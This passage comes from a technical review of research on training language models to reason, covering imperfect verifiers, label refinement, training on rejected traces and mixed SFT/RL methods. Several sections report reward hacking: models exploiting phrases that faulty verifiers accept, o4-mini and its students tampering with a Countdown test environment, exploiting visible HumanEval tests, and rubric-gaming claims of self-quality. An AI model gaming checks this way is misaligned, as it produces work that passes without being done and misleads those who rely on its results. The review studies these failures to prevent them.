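where Sₜ is the set of sampled responses that contain the trigger and A* is the advantage under the exact check. A positive value means that responses with the trigger are better than average. They ran 51 more experiments, each rewarding a different three-word phrase. Four of them show the pattern.

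| Rewarded phrase | Frequency before training | C(t) | Final share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |

Rewarding phrases associated with good work led to plateaus. Rewarding "Reason step by", a common phrase associated with bad work, led the model to repeat its prompt instead of answering. "Let me verify" was also associated with bad work, but it was rarer, so it faded before the model could learn to rely on it.

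A verifier's error rate before training would have been a poor predictor of how well the trained model performed. The verifier that rejected English started with a J near zero but still produced a good model, while a trigger with a very low initial false-positive rate could ruin a model. Accepting near misses on only one side of the true value gave worse results than accepting them on both sides, even though it let through fewer wrong answers at first.

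The starting model matters for the same reason. An instruction-tuned Qwen model never wrote "python" and so trained as if the fault didn't exist. SFT can also introduce a trigger. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which researchers trained six models on demonstrations, only 1.2% of which contained reward hacking. Two of the six, both Qwen models, began to hack within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and their true performance collapsed. Without the demonstrations, two of eight models learned to hack, and their true performance levelled off.

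Egashira and colleagues also tested whether occasional use of the exact check could prevent these failures. When they used it on one step in ten, runs that had previously plateaued were only delayed. The "python" runs still collapsed at that rate and needed the exact check on every second step. In most cases, the models kept the trigger and combined it with correct arithmetic. The faulty verifier then accepted every answer, so the models learned only from the steps with the exact check.

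Judging models have similar faults that nobody planted. In the survey by Gupta and Joshi, one policy learned to begin 94% of its outputs with "Thought Process:", which its judge accepted as a solution. When Plesner and colleagues replaced the Python tests with a 4-billion-parameter judge, the policy peaked at 0.704 and then declined while the judge's scores kept rising. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the policy reached 0.871. Both judges accepted over 90% of correct programs, but the smaller one also accepted more wrong ones. Plesner and colleagues did only one run with each judge and did not identify what the policy had learned to exploit.

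### Replacing labels with the model's own answers

One remedy for wrong reference answers is to correct them using the model's own answers. In *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) first divide wrong labels into active ones, which the model can produce, and inactive ones, which it cannot. If the stored answer to the marble problem were 5/7, no response would match it and the model would learn nothing from the problem. If it were 1/2, training would reinforce the mistake of dividing the number of red marbles by the number of other marbles.

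Yang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base with half of the labels wrong and tracked its majority answer, the one that most of its responses to a problem gave. Early in training, this answer became correct more often on both correctly and wrongly labelled problems. Later, its accuracy on the wrongly labelled problems fell behind its accuracy on the others. They attribute the early gains to shared parameters, because learning to solve one problem helps with others.

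Their method, Online Label Refinement, tries to use the early gains before the wrong labels take effect. After a few initial epochs, it replaces a problem's label with the majority answer if two conditions hold:

- The majority answer's share of the responses has been rising, as measured by the slope of a line fitted over the epochs.
- The current majority answer is also the one that has been in the majority most often so far.

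Suppose the stored answer is 1/2, but the model's most common answer is 1/3, which appears in three, then four, then five of eight responses in successive epochs. Because the most common answer has not changed and its share rises by 0.125 per epoch, 1/3 replaces 1/2 as the label if the threshold is below 0.125.

With 800 training problems and half of the labels inactive, the method raised the average score on six mathematics benchmarks from 36.1 to 44.9, a score close to that with only 10% inactive labels. At 10%, the method added 0.4 points. Across noise levels from 10% to 90%, it gained an average of 3.6 points with inactive labels and 3.9 with active ones.

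The supporting theorem assumes that the right answer is more likely than the wrong label at the start, and that updates on correctly labelled problems help with the others. The share of wrong labels must also stay below a threshold,

ρ_c = γG_c / (γG_c + G_n),

where γ measures how much the problems help each other, and G_c and G_n are the average sizes of the advantages from correct and wrong labels. If these sizes are equal and γ is 0.5, the threshold is one third.

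Labels like Zhu and Kang's may break the first assumption, because they are mistakes that the model tends to make. The majority answer is then likely to match the wrong label, so the method leaves that label in place. Yang and colleagues' active labels also came from the model's own wrong answers, but the model generated them during training. They may therefore have changed between epochs, unlike the mistakes in a real answer key.

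The method can also overwrite a correct label. A model that confuses odds with probability, for example, might usually answer 1/2 and almost never the correct 1/3. The correct label then rarely produces a reward, so it has little influence on training. If training on other problems makes the confusion more common, 1/2 becomes a stable and growing majority and replaces 1/3 as the label. The verifier then rewards 1/2, which makes that answer more common still, and the method counts the increase as further evidence for it. Sampling more responses would only make the majority clearer. If 1/3 had come from a demonstrator, the method would have discarded the demonstrator's judgment on a problem where the model most needed it.

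How often this could happen depends on how hard the problems are. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which the majority answer was wrong on 26% of MATH-500 problems and 73% of AIME 2024 problems. They also describe a run that used only majority answers as labels. Reward accuracy fell from about 0.80 to 0.48 within 260 steps, while the rewards kept rising. Online Label Refinement is more cautious because it keeps the original label unless both conditions hold, but neither condition uses outside information about which answer is right.

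### What remains of the dispute

Gupta and Joshi attribute most of the disagreement to the type of error, since one side flipped verdicts at random and the other used wrong references that followed the model's own mistakes. The distinction is valid, but wrong references are not more harmful than flipped verdicts at every error rate. Training failed when verdicts were flipped on half of the problems, which rewarded every wrong answer to those problems. When half of the references were wrong, each rewarded just one wrong answer, and models finished only a few points behind clean training.

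The two sides also use different baselines. Lv, Xie and colleagues emphasise a gain of 67 points over the untrained model, while Zhu and Kang emphasise the gap from clean training. Compared with clean training, flipping the rewards on 40% of the problems lowered the MATH-500 score by 3.8 points, which is not far from the losses when half of the reference answers were wrong.

The training budget accounts for some of the remaining differences. A run slowed by random errors looks like a failure if it stops early, even though longer training might still improve it. More training won't help once performance starts to decline. With all references wrong, Zhu and Kang's model peaked at around step 200 of 600 and then got worse.

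Model family affects the size of the losses more than their direction. Rejecting half of the right answers at random lowered OLMo3-7B's score by 13.5 points in the arithmetic experiments and Qwen3-1.7B's by only 1.5. The BIRD losses appeared in Llama, DeepSeek and GPT-OSS models as well as Qwen. Llama-3.1-8B's collapse under random flips is harder to interpret, because the same model was unstable in Plesner and colleagues' experiments even with clean rewards. Its score there fell from a best of 0.658 to 0.505 by the end of training.

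In Gupta and Joshi's survey, 44 of the 46 studies that train a model use a Qwen model. Most published estimates of how much error a model can tolerate therefore come from one model family, often on benchmarks that some Qwen models have partly memorised.

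## Experiments with demonstrations that fail the check

Deleting every demonstration that the verifier rejects settles each conflict over an answer in the verifier's favour before training begins. Several groups have tested what is lost by this deletion by training models on both accepted and rejected demonstrations, or on the rejected ones alone. Most of their demonstrations are traces, in which a model writes out its reasoning and then gives a final answer.

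### Training on rejected traces

In *Incentivizing Strong Reasoning from Weak Supervision*, Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2025) used small models to teach larger ones. Each teacher had already been trained with GRPO and wrote one solution to each of the harder problems in the MATH training set. The students then learned to imitate either all of these solutions, only those with correct final answers, or only those with incorrect final answers. The table shows the students' average accuracy on five benchmarks.

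| Student | Teacher | Before training | All traces | Correct only | Incorrect only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 1.5B | 30.7% | 45.6% | 50.8% | 43.8% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 7B | 35.9% | 50.0% | 53.2% | 50.3% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 14B | 38.9% | 58.7% | 59.8% | 55.9% |

Training on incorrect traces alone raised the 7B student's average by 13 points, but part of this gain probably came from formatting. The GPQA benchmark offers four choices per question, and the student scored 14.1% on it before training, well below the 25% expected from guessing. It must often have failed to give a readable choice. Its rise to 35.9% on GPQA accounts for 4.3 of the 13 points.

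Every student did best when trained on only the correct traces, even though there were fewer of them than in the full set. The size of the advantage is uncertain because each model answered each question once and one benchmark, AMC, has only 40 questions. AMC accounts for four of the seven points by which the 7B student did better with correct traces than with incorrect ones.

In *Shape of Thought*, Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) added human-written solutions to the comparison. They sampled 64 solutions per problem from Gemma-2-27B and, where possible, kept one that passed the check and one that failed it. The table gives each student's best test accuracy during training, which overstates the results for every training set.

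| Task | Student | Human-written | Model-written, incorrect | Model-written, correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | Gemma-2-2B | 17% | 19% | 23% |
| MATH | Llama-3.1-8B | 19% | 23% | 22% |
| GSM8K | Gemma-2-2B | 29% | 40% | 38% |
| GSM8K | Llama-3.1-8B | 39% | 59% | 58% |
| MBPP (Python) | Gemma-2-2B | 22% | 26% | 29% |
| MBPP (Python) | Llama-3.1-8B | 40% | 43% | 49% |
| Countdown | Gemma-2-2B | – | 16% | 36% |
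| Countdown | Llama-3.1-8B | – | 21% | 38% |

Incorrect model-written traces outperformed correct human-written ones in every comparison here. Qwen2.5-1.5B, which already solved most of the mathematics problems, gained little from any of the mathematics sets. On Countdown, where the model must combine given numbers to reach a target, incorrect traces were about half as useful as correct ones.

In *Hint Tuning*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) report the result most favourable to keeping rejected traces. Their method teaches a reasoning model to write less by training it on shortened versions of its own traces. When they kept only the 421 of 1,000 traces that had correct answers, accuracy fell from 50.0% to 43.3% on the AIME 2025 competition and from 53.3% to 33.3% on HMMT 2025.

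Each competition has 30 problems, and the scores are consistent with a single attempt at each problem, so the gaps are two problems and six problems. In the paper's main results, which average 16 attempts, the unfiltered method scored 59.4% and 32.7% on the same two competitions, apparently with the same model. The 32.7% is slightly below the filtered set's 33.3%. The model scored 73.3% on AIME before this training, so training on either set lowered its score there.

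A larger study, *OpenThoughts* (Guha, Marten and colleagues, 2025), found little effect either way. The researchers tried many ways of verifying and filtering a teacher's answers, and none significantly improved the student. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 31,600 examples for each strategy, so filtering did not leave the student with less data. However, their filters included judging models and majority votes, which also make mistakes.

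### A task where rejected traces did harm

Kabra, Jha and Reddy (2025), in *Reasoning Towards Fairness*, found a much larger benefit from filtering. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on reasoning traces that a 32-billion-parameter model wrote for SQuAD, a set of reading comprehension questions, some of which the passage doesn't answer. They then tested the fine-tuned model on BBQ, a benchmark for social stereotypes. A model does well on BBQ if it gives the answer when the passage states it and otherwise declines to guess. The table shows the results for questions about nationality, and the results for age and religion follow the same pattern.

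| Traces used for training | Passage leaves the answer open | Passage states the answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.3% | 68.8% |
| Correct only | 80.4% | 94.5% |
| All | 57.3% | 82.3% |
| Incorrect only | 13.7% | 15.0% |

After training on incorrect traces, the model could rarely give an answer that was stated in the passage. The experiment doesn't show whether it had learned to misread passages or to phrase its answers badly. The second is possible because the same kind of string match sorted the traces and scored the test. A trace with the right answer in an unexpected form would have been sorted as incorrect, and a model that copied the form would have failed the test for the same reason.

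The length and content of the traces may also explain why the harm was much greater on SQuAD than in mathematics. The final answer is a tiny part of a long mathematics trace, so it contributes little to the SFT loss. Incorrect SQuAD traces averaged only 244 tokens, and a reading comprehension question has fewer intermediate results that could be right when the answer is wrong.

### Why a rejected trace can still be useful

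A demonstration can fail the check even when nearly every step in it is sound. For example, a demonstrator might count 36 marbles, write 12/36 and then reduce it to 1/4 instead of 1/3. Chandra and colleagues found real examples of this. In one problem, the task is to count the ways a student can choose four courses from six, if the four must include English and at least one of the two mathematics courses. A rejected trace had the right three cases but gave six ways instead of three for two of them, so its answer was 15. An accepted trace included the first case three times and reached the right answer, 9, by luck.

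They read ten rejected traces from Gemma-2-27B and found only minor problems in six and thoroughly wrong reasoning in four. Of ten accepted traces, four had flawed reasoning. The sample is tiny, but it makes one alternative explanation unlikely, that the checker had rejected many correct traces. If 38.5% of the rejections had been mistaken, as in the audit by Xu and colleagues, the chance that all ten rejected traces contained errors would be below 1%.

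To test whether the sound steps matter, Chandra and colleagues asked Gemma-2-27B for solutions that were wrong throughout, with invented formulas and false lemmas. They trained Gemma-2-2B on a mix of these solutions and correct traces.

| Share of thoroughly flawed traces | Best accuracy on MATH |
|---|---|
| 0% | 23% |
| 25% | 18% |
| 50% | 14% |
| 75% | 12% |
| 100% | 8% |

Training on thoroughly flawed traces lowered accuracy below the untrained model's 12%, while training on ordinary rejected traces raised it to 19%. The student could predict the flawed traces about as easily as the correct ones, but their familiar wording did not make up for the bad reasoning.

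Familiar wording helps when the reasoning is sound. Gemma-2-9B scored 30% on MATH after training on human solutions, 37% after training on Gemma-2-27B's paraphrases of those solutions, and 34% after training on the larger model's own correct traces. Some of the advantage that incorrect model-written traces have over human solutions therefore comes from style. Comparing incorrect traces with correct ones from the same teacher better measures how much the errors reduce accuracy.

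Sound steps are not always necessary, though. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) trained small models from scratch to find paths through mazes, using examples that gave a record of a search algorithm's steps before each solution. Models trained with these records swapped between mazes, so that the steps were unrelated to the problem, performed about as well as models trained with the right records, and better on unfamiliar kinds of maze. The final paths in the swapped demonstrations were still correct, so a check on answers would have accepted all of them. A pretrained model that has already learned some mathematics may use such records differently from a model trained from scratch on one task.

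Filtering also changes which problems remain. In *Hint Tuning*, it removed mainly long traces on difficult problems and cut the spread of trace lengths by more than three quarters. Fan and colleagues attribute the loss in accuracy to these changes. *OpenMMReasoner* (2025) found that filtering by difficulty, or removing very short examples, lowered performance in a model that reasons about images, but neither filter was based on whether answers were correct. The traces removed by the SQuAD filter were also longer on average, but that filter greatly improved the model.

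*Shape of Thought* partially controls for difficulty on MATH, because at least 4,385 problems appeared in both the correct and the incorrect set. Gemma-2-2B scored four points higher when trained on the correct traces, while Llama-3.1-8B scored one point higher when trained on the incorrect ones. On GSM8K, both students did slightly better with incorrect traces. Those traces came from the 594 problems that the teacher got wrong at least once, which were probably harder, whereas the correct traces came from a random sample. Removing wrong answers may therefore help less than it otherwise would, because it also removes hard problems. A developer could keep those problems by sampling the teacher on them again, but might then collect more solutions that match wrong reference answers.

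Differences in sample size explain less. Chandra and colleagues used sets of nearly equal size, and Kabra and colleagues got almost the same results with a fifth of their correct traces. When Fan and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 500 and on 1,000 of their unfiltered examples, accuracy on AIME 2024 differed by only 2.5 points.

### Demonstrations that pass but should not

A filter can also let through demonstrations that earned reward by cheating. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment on inherited reward hacking that Gupta and Joshi describe. In it, a model works on Countdown puzzles in a small programming environment, where it can pass the check either by solving the puzzle or by tampering with the environment. A separate exact check, not used in training, measured how often the models really solved the puzzles.

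OpenAI's o4-mini wrote about 16,000 demonstrations, and Khalifa and colleagues kept the 15,599 that passed the ordinary check. No one asked o4-mini to hack, but it sometimes tampered when it could not find a solution, and 1.2% of the kept demonstrations contained tampering. So on the puzzles o4-mini could not solve, the filter removed failed attempts without tampering and kept the hacks.

After SFT, the students still almost never hacked, so a test at that point would have found little wrong. Reinforcement learning then made hacking common in two of the six models. One of these, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, hacked in 96% of its responses by the end of this training. GRPO can amplify a rare hack quickly because the hack is often the only accepted response to a hard puzzle, which gives it a large advantage.

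The other four models could also learn to hack. Khalifa and colleagues built sets of 2,000 demonstrations, of which 5%, 10% or 20% were hacks, and trained three smaller models on them. Llama-3.2-3B, which had hacked in fewer than 20% of its responses after the original demonstrations, reached about 80% with each of the new sets. The original set contained about 187 hacks and the 5% set only 100, so the share of hacks seems to matter more than their number.

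The demonstrations may also have taught a particular way of hacking. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct almost always hacked by tampering with the check, while Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which learned to hack through reinforcement learning alone, changed the puzzle into one it could solve. The models differ in size, so the demonstrations may not be the only cause of this difference. The hacking also spread beyond the puzzles. On HumanEval, where the models could see some of the tests, the share of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's passing solutions that a judging model flagged as exploiting those tests rose from 3% to 38%.

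When Khalifa and colleagues removed the hacks from the demonstrations and repeated the same reinforcement learning with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, hacking stayed near zero. The model solved about 78% of the puzzles, more than with any other remedy they tried. Prompts that forbade tampering also suppressed hacking, but the model solved at most about 40%. Filtering the demonstrations requires the exact check only once, on a fixed set, whereas the runs that collapsed in Egashira and colleagues' experiments required it on every second training step.

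Demonstrations can encourage hacking even when they would not be considered hacks themselves. In *OPD Before RL* (2026), a teacher wrote answers to science questions to satisfy a grading rubric. After a student went through SFT on these answers and 600 steps of reinforcement learning, a keyword search flagged 75.2% of its responses for claims about their own quality or compliance with the rubric. When the judge regraded the flagged responses with instructions to give no credit for such claims, the student's overall score fell from 0.830 to 0.404. With on-policy distillation in place of SFT, the search flagged only 1.7% of responses, and regrading barely changed the score.

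### Errors that later training can correct

If the verifier rarely rejects correct answers, a failed check is good evidence that a demonstration's final answer is wrong. It is much weaker evidence that the reasoning is wrong, and the reasoning is most of what SFT teaches. Deleting the demonstration is safest in tasks like reading comprehension, where the model learns mostly from the answer. It is least clearly justified when the demonstration is a long solution to a hard problem and no correct solution is available to replace it.

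The choice also depends on whether reinforcement learning follows. Reinforcement learning can correct wrong answers learned from demonstrations that a verifier-based filter would remove, provided that the student sometimes gives the right answer. But it will reinforce hacks learned from demonstrations that the filter would keep.

*Countdown-Code* demonstrates the amplification. However, the studies of rejected traces stopped after SFT, and Chandra and colleagues leave the effect on later reinforcement learning to future work. If a developer can check only some demonstrations by hand, o4-mini's behaviour suggests starting with the accepted ones on the hardest problems, where a genuine solution is least likely.

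## Comparisons of ways to mix demonstrations and rewards

Mixed-policy training uses demonstrations and the model's own rewarded attempts in a single stage, so each method needs a rule for how much weight to give a demonstration when it conflicts with the verifier's reward. Researchers have compared these methods mainly by their scores on mathematics benchmarks, and two software bugs distorted many of the comparisons.

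### A demonstration in the reward group

Yan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason under Off-Policy Guidance*, put a demonstration into the GRPO group. In their method, LUFFY, the model writes seven responses to a prompt, a demonstration from DeepSeek-R1 is the eighth, and the verifier scores all of them. LUFFY doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so a response's advantage is its reward minus the group's average reward. If k of the model's seven responses pass, the demonstration's advantage is (7 − k)/8 when the verifier accepts it and −k/8 when the verifier rejects it.

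| Attempts that pass | Advantage of an accepted demonstration | Advantage of a rejected demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 7 | +7/8 | 0 |
| 1 of 7 | +6/8 | −1/8 |
| 4 of 7 | +3/8 | −4/8 |
| 7 of 7 | 0 | −7/8 |

Suppose the demonstrator answers the marble problem with 12/36 and the verifier accepts only "1/3". If the model's seven attempts also fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the correct demonstration. If one attempt passes, its advantage is +7/8, and the demonstration and the failed attempts each get −1/8. Training then lowers the probability of every token in the demonstration, including the correct count of 36 marbles. This penalty grows as the model learns to write 1/3 more often.

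The size of the update also depends on the probability the model assigns to each demonstrated token. When reinforcement learning uses text from another model, it normally multiplies each token's update by the trained model's probability for the token, divided by the other model's. Yan and colleagues set the other model's probability to 1, which leaves the trained model's probability, p, as the weight, as in dynamic fine-tuning. In their experiments, training then reinforced demonstrated tokens that were already likely and neglected unlikely ones. They therefore replaced p with p/(p + 0.1) in the objective, which changes the weight to 0.1p/(p + 0.1)². This weight is largest when p is 0.1.

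### Switching, adding and continuing

*Learning What Reinforcement Learning Can't* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2025) first trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B separately with SFT and reinforcement learning and tracked its accuracy on 1,000 questions. SFT helped more than reinforcement learning on questions the model had failed all eight times, but it also made the model fail some questions it used to answer. Their method, ReLIFT, therefore runs GRPO and collects a demonstration for each question on which every attempt fails. It discards demonstrations whose final answers don't match the reference, and takes an SFT step once the remaining ones fill a batch.

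Lv, Zuo and colleagues described SFT and reinforcement learning as parts of one objective and built a method, HPT, that chooses between them for each question. HPT samples eight attempts at the question. If the share that passes is at or below a threshold, it uses only SFT; otherwise, it uses only reinforcement learning. The threshold is 0 for Qwen models and 2/8 for Llama. HPT never runs the verifier on the demonstration.

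*SRFT* (2025) adds the demonstration loss and the reward loss in every batch. Their weights depend on the model's entropy, a measure of how evenly it spreads probability over possible next tokens. According to Lv and colleagues' comparison of the gradients, SRFT also includes the demonstration in the group of responses used to compute the reward loss. If the verifier rejects a demonstration, the demonstration loss can therefore raise its probability while the reward loss lowers it.

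Prefix-RFT, from *Blending Supervised and Reinforcement Fine-Tuning with Prefix Sampling* (2025), gives the model the beginning of a demonstration and has it write the rest. If the prefix ends at "12 are red, which makes", the model may continue with 1/3 and earn the reward. The model can then learn from the demonstrator's sound reasoning even though the complete demonstration would fail the check.

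*On-Policy RL Meets Off-Policy Experts* (Zhang, Xie et al., 2026) adds μ times the SFT loss to 1 − μ times the GRPO loss. One version of the method, CHORD-μ, lowers μ from 0.9 to 0.05 over the first 200 steps. Another, CHORD-φ, keeps μ at 0.1 and multiplies the loss on each demonstrated token by p(1 − p), where p is the model's probability for that token.

The next table shows how one update would change the model if the demonstrator wrote "12/36" and the verifier accepted only "1/3". It leaves out Prefix-RFT because its result depends on where the prefix ends, and it assumes that CHORD receives both signals on this prompt.

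| Method | No attempt gives 1/3 | One attempt gives 1/3 |
|---|---|---|
| LUFFY | No change | Toward 1/3, away from the demonstration |
| ReLIFT | No change | Toward 1/3 |
| HPT, threshold 0 | Toward 12/36 | Toward 1/3 |
| HPT, threshold 2/8 | Toward 12/36 | Toward 12/36 |
| SRFT | Toward 12/36 | Depends on the weights |
| CHORD | Toward 12/36 | Depends on μ |

HPT can drive the model to either answer, depending on where it starts. Let q be the probability of 1/3, treat each answer as a single token, and give both losses the same step size. With a threshold of 0 and no division by the standard deviation, the average push toward 12/36 is proportional to

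(1 − q)⁷ − 7/8,

which is positive when q is below about 1.9%. Below that point, SFT makes 1/3 rarer, which makes further SFT more likely, and the demonstrator's answer takes over. Above it, the verifier's answer does. With the Llama threshold of 2/8, the tipping point rises to about 36%. Dividing by the standard deviation would remove the tipping point at a threshold of 0, because it enlarges the reward for rare successes.

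The methods also differ in how strongly they imitate unfamiliar text. This table gives the weight each method applies to the update for a single demonstrated token. LUFFY then multiplies this weight by the demonstration's advantage, and CHORD-φ multiplies it by μ.

| Model's probability for the token | SFT | LUFFY | CHORD-φ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.14 | 0.25 |
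| 0.9 | 1 | 0.09 | 0.09 |

Zhang and colleagues give very unlikely tokens little weight so that demonstrations don't disrupt what the model already does well. This also makes the model learn slowly from a demonstrator whose reasoning is new to it.

### What happened when the baselines were fixed

Most of these methods appeared to beat the ordinary pipeline of SFT followed by reinforcement learning. In *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning*, Limozin, Durech and colleagues (2026) found that the pipeline had done worse because its SFT stage was faulty.

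The more harmful bug was in DeepSpeed, a library for training large models. To save memory, training software often splits a batch into micro-batches and adds up their gradients before updating the model. From September 2024, if a developer kept the optimizer in the computer's main memory, DeepSpeed passed on only the gradients of the first micro-batch. The other bug was in OpenRLHF, a training framework, which averaged the loss within each mini-batch and then averaged those averages, so tokens in mini-batches with little text counted for more. The DeepSpeed bug weakened only the baselines, because the mixed methods ran on different software that didn't have it.

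With both bugs, SFT on Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 48.3 on six benchmarks. Fixing only the loss bug raised the average to 49.1, fixing only the optimizer bug raised it to 53.4, and fixing both raised it to 54.0. An independent implementation scored 53.8.

Limozin and colleagues then compared the corrected pipeline with five mixed methods. They reran LUFFY and ReLIFT and took the scores for the other three from the original papers.

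| Training | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, six mathematics benchmarks | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, three other benchmarks | Llama-3.1-8B, five mathematics benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 52.2 | 52.4 | 33.9 |
| SFT, then 500 steps of RL | 57.0 | 59.9 | 43.7 |
| SFT, then 50 steps of RL | 55.6 | 59.2 | – |
| LUFFY | 46.3 | 58.0 | 14.4 |
| ReLIFT | 48.8 | 56.2 | 15.6 |
| SRFT | 53.2 | 62.5 | 16.2 |
| Prefix-RFT | 51.8 | 58.4 | 17.0 |
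| HPT | 52.7 | 59.0 | 21.5 |

In mathematics, SFT followed by reinforcement learning scored 3.8 points higher than the best mixed method on Qwen and 22.2 points higher on Llama. The version with 50 steps of reinforcement learning also needed less computation than LUFFY or ReLIFT. SRFT did better on the three benchmarks outside mathematics.

The margins over individual methods are less certain than the ranking. Limozin and colleagues ran LUFFY and ReLIFT only once each, and their LUFFY run scored 3.8 points below the 50.1 that Yan and colleagues reported. Even that 50.1 is 6.9 points below the corrected pipeline's score. SRFT's score varies more, since Lv and colleagues got only 44.2 when they reimplemented it.

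The bugs don't account for every weak baseline. SRFT's comparison used a learning rate for SFT ten times lower than for the other methods, and when Limozin and colleagues copied its settings, SFT scored 48.3 instead of 53.8. Lv and colleagues reported 46.5 for SFT followed by GRPO, 6.2 points below HPT. The corrected pipeline scores 4.3 points above HPT. Limozin and colleagues could not confirm which SFT settings HPT and ReLIFT used, so they are only assuming that the bugs affected those baselines.

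They attribute the pipeline's success to the rewards available when reinforcement learning starts. After SFT, Qwen passed the check on more than 80% of its training attempts at that point, and Llama on about 60%. Llama never exceeded 30% in 500 steps of LUFFY or ReLIFT. LUFFY's token weights may be part of the reason. If every attempt fails, a demonstrated token with a probability of 0.01 gets a weight of about 0.07 after being multiplied by the advantage of 7/8, compared with 1 under SFT.

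The experiments covered only mathematics training and two models. They also do not show whether a mixed stage would help after a proper round of SFT, which none of the five original papers tested.

### Other comparisons

None of the five groups appears to have published a rebuttal. Ding, Chen and colleagues (2025) had also found that SFT followed by reinforcement learning did better than doing both at once. They questioned whether the mixed methods' results would hold with more than about 46,000 demonstrations.

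The reinforcement learning baselines may have been too weak as well. Yan, Schwing and Wang (2026), in *Boosting Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Randomly Selected Few-Shot Guidance*, raised the learning rate for plain GRPO from 0.000001 to 0.000005. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B then averaged 39.8 on six benchmarks without any demonstrations. With 128 demonstrations, LUFFY scored 37.9, CHORD-φ 37.6, HPT 38.8 and ReLIFT 40.5. Having so few demonstrations made this a hard test for most of these methods, which were built for thousands, but plain GRPO also matched ReLIFT trained on the full dataset.

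SFT can also look weak because it uses less data. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, point out that reinforcement learning usually trains on eight responses per prompt while SFT trains on one. They used SFT to train Qwen2.5-7B on about 138,000 responses, as many as reinforcement learning had used, and it did about as well as the model trained with reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks outside mathematics. About 98,000 of the responses had wrong final answers, but adding them improved the results.

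Some evidence still favours mixing when a model gets many attempts at each problem. *MOER* (2026) compared SFT with two mixed methods, LUFFY and its own, on the AIME 2025 competition. SFT was slightly ahead with up to 16 attempts per problem. With 256 attempts, the mixed methods solved 66.7% of problems at least once and SFT solved 60.5%. The gap is about two problems, and the comparison did not include SFT followed by reinforcement learning. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026), running an SFT update and a reinforcement learning update in parallel at each step also raised the solve rate over many attempts but lowered accuracy on the first attempt.

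### Demonstrations that had already passed the check

LUFFY, ReLIFT, SRFT, Prefix-RFT and HPT all used the same training dataset, OpenR1-Math-46k-8192. Yan and colleagues built it from about 94,000 mathematics problems with solutions by DeepSeek-R1. They removed solutions longer than 8,192 tokens and solutions that Math-Verify marked wrong, which left about 46,000 problems. They also used Math-Verify as the reward.

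Almost every demonstration in these experiments had therefore passed the check that later supplied the reward. In LUFFY's first table, only the column for accepted demonstrations applies, and HPT's training data contained no rejected demonstrations. The verifier had accepted any wrong answers that remained.

CHORD's experiments avoided conflicts in another way, by never giving a prompt both a demonstration and a reward. Zhang and colleagues drew 5,000 problems for SFT and a separate 20,000 for reinforcement learning. These comparisons therefore provide little evidence about which signal prevails when the two favor different answers. *Blending Supervised and Reinforcement Fine-Tuning with Prefix Sampling* leaves noisy rewards to future work, and *SRFT* does the same for imperfect demonstrations.

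The demonstrations and the rewards could still pull the model toward different styles. DeepSeek-R1's mathematics solutions in CHORD's data averaged 6,132 tokens, while the untrained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct averaged 659. The verifier did not score length, and the trained models ended up at very different lengths:

| Training | Average length of mathematics responses |
|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning only | 1,423 tokens |
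| One epoch of SFT, then reinforcement learning | 1,322 tokens |
| Best SFT run, then reinforcement learning | 4,830 tokens |
| CHORD-μ | 6,081 tokens |
| CHORD-φ | 2,444 tokens |

The model trained with CHORD-μ nearly matched the demonstrator's response length, even though μ had fallen to 0.05. When reinforcement learning followed only one epoch of SFT, it nearly erased the demonstrator's influence on length. For habits that the verifier does not score, the outcome thus depends on how thoroughly the model learned them from the demonstrator.

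Using both signals on the same prompts can also hurt performance, even when they agree about the answer. Yan, Schwing and Wang normally used their 128 demonstrated problems only for SFT in the HPT and ReLIFT runs. When they added reinforcement learning on those problems, HPT's score fell from 38.8 to 32.0 and ReLIFT's from 40.5 to 38.2. They suspect that the model overfitted the problems during reinforcement learning and that SFT then changed it too abruptly.

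### Measuring conflict between the updates

Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Decouple before Integration*, looked for conflict in the model's parameters. They trained with SFT and GRPO jointly and reported that the "gradient conflict ratio" stayed between 0.499 and 0.513 for the first 100 steps, which they take as evidence of persistent conflict.

If the ratio is the share of parameters that the two gradients push in opposite directions, it doesn't support that conclusion. Two unrelated gradients would disagree on about half of the parameters by chance, so a ratio near 0.5 suggests that the updates are largely unrelated. Sustained conflict should raise the ratio well above 0.5.

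They also compared two finished models, one trained with SFT and one with RLVR, by subtracting the original parameters from each. The SFT changes were about 30 times larger overall, and 44.9% of parameters had moved in opposite directions, slightly fewer than expected by chance. The demonstrations and rewards agreed about the answers, so these measurements don't cover conflicts over correctness.

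Their method, DoTS, trains the two models separately and merges them afterwards. It works in three steps:

- It keeps the largest 30% of each model's parameter changes, sets the rest to zero, and rescales what remains to its original overall size.
- It multiplies each set of changes by a coefficient and adds both to the original model.
- It tries 100 pairs of coefficients on 64 problems without reference answers, and looks for a pair that makes the merged model's answers consistent without making its text less predictable.

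When Yuan and colleagues kept only the largest 10% of changes in each model and set the rest to zero, the share of opposing changes fell from 48.3% to 7.1%. Most of that drop is automatic, because a change set to zero can't oppose another. The pruning raised the merged Qwen2.5-Math-7B model's average score only from 49.1 to 49.3.

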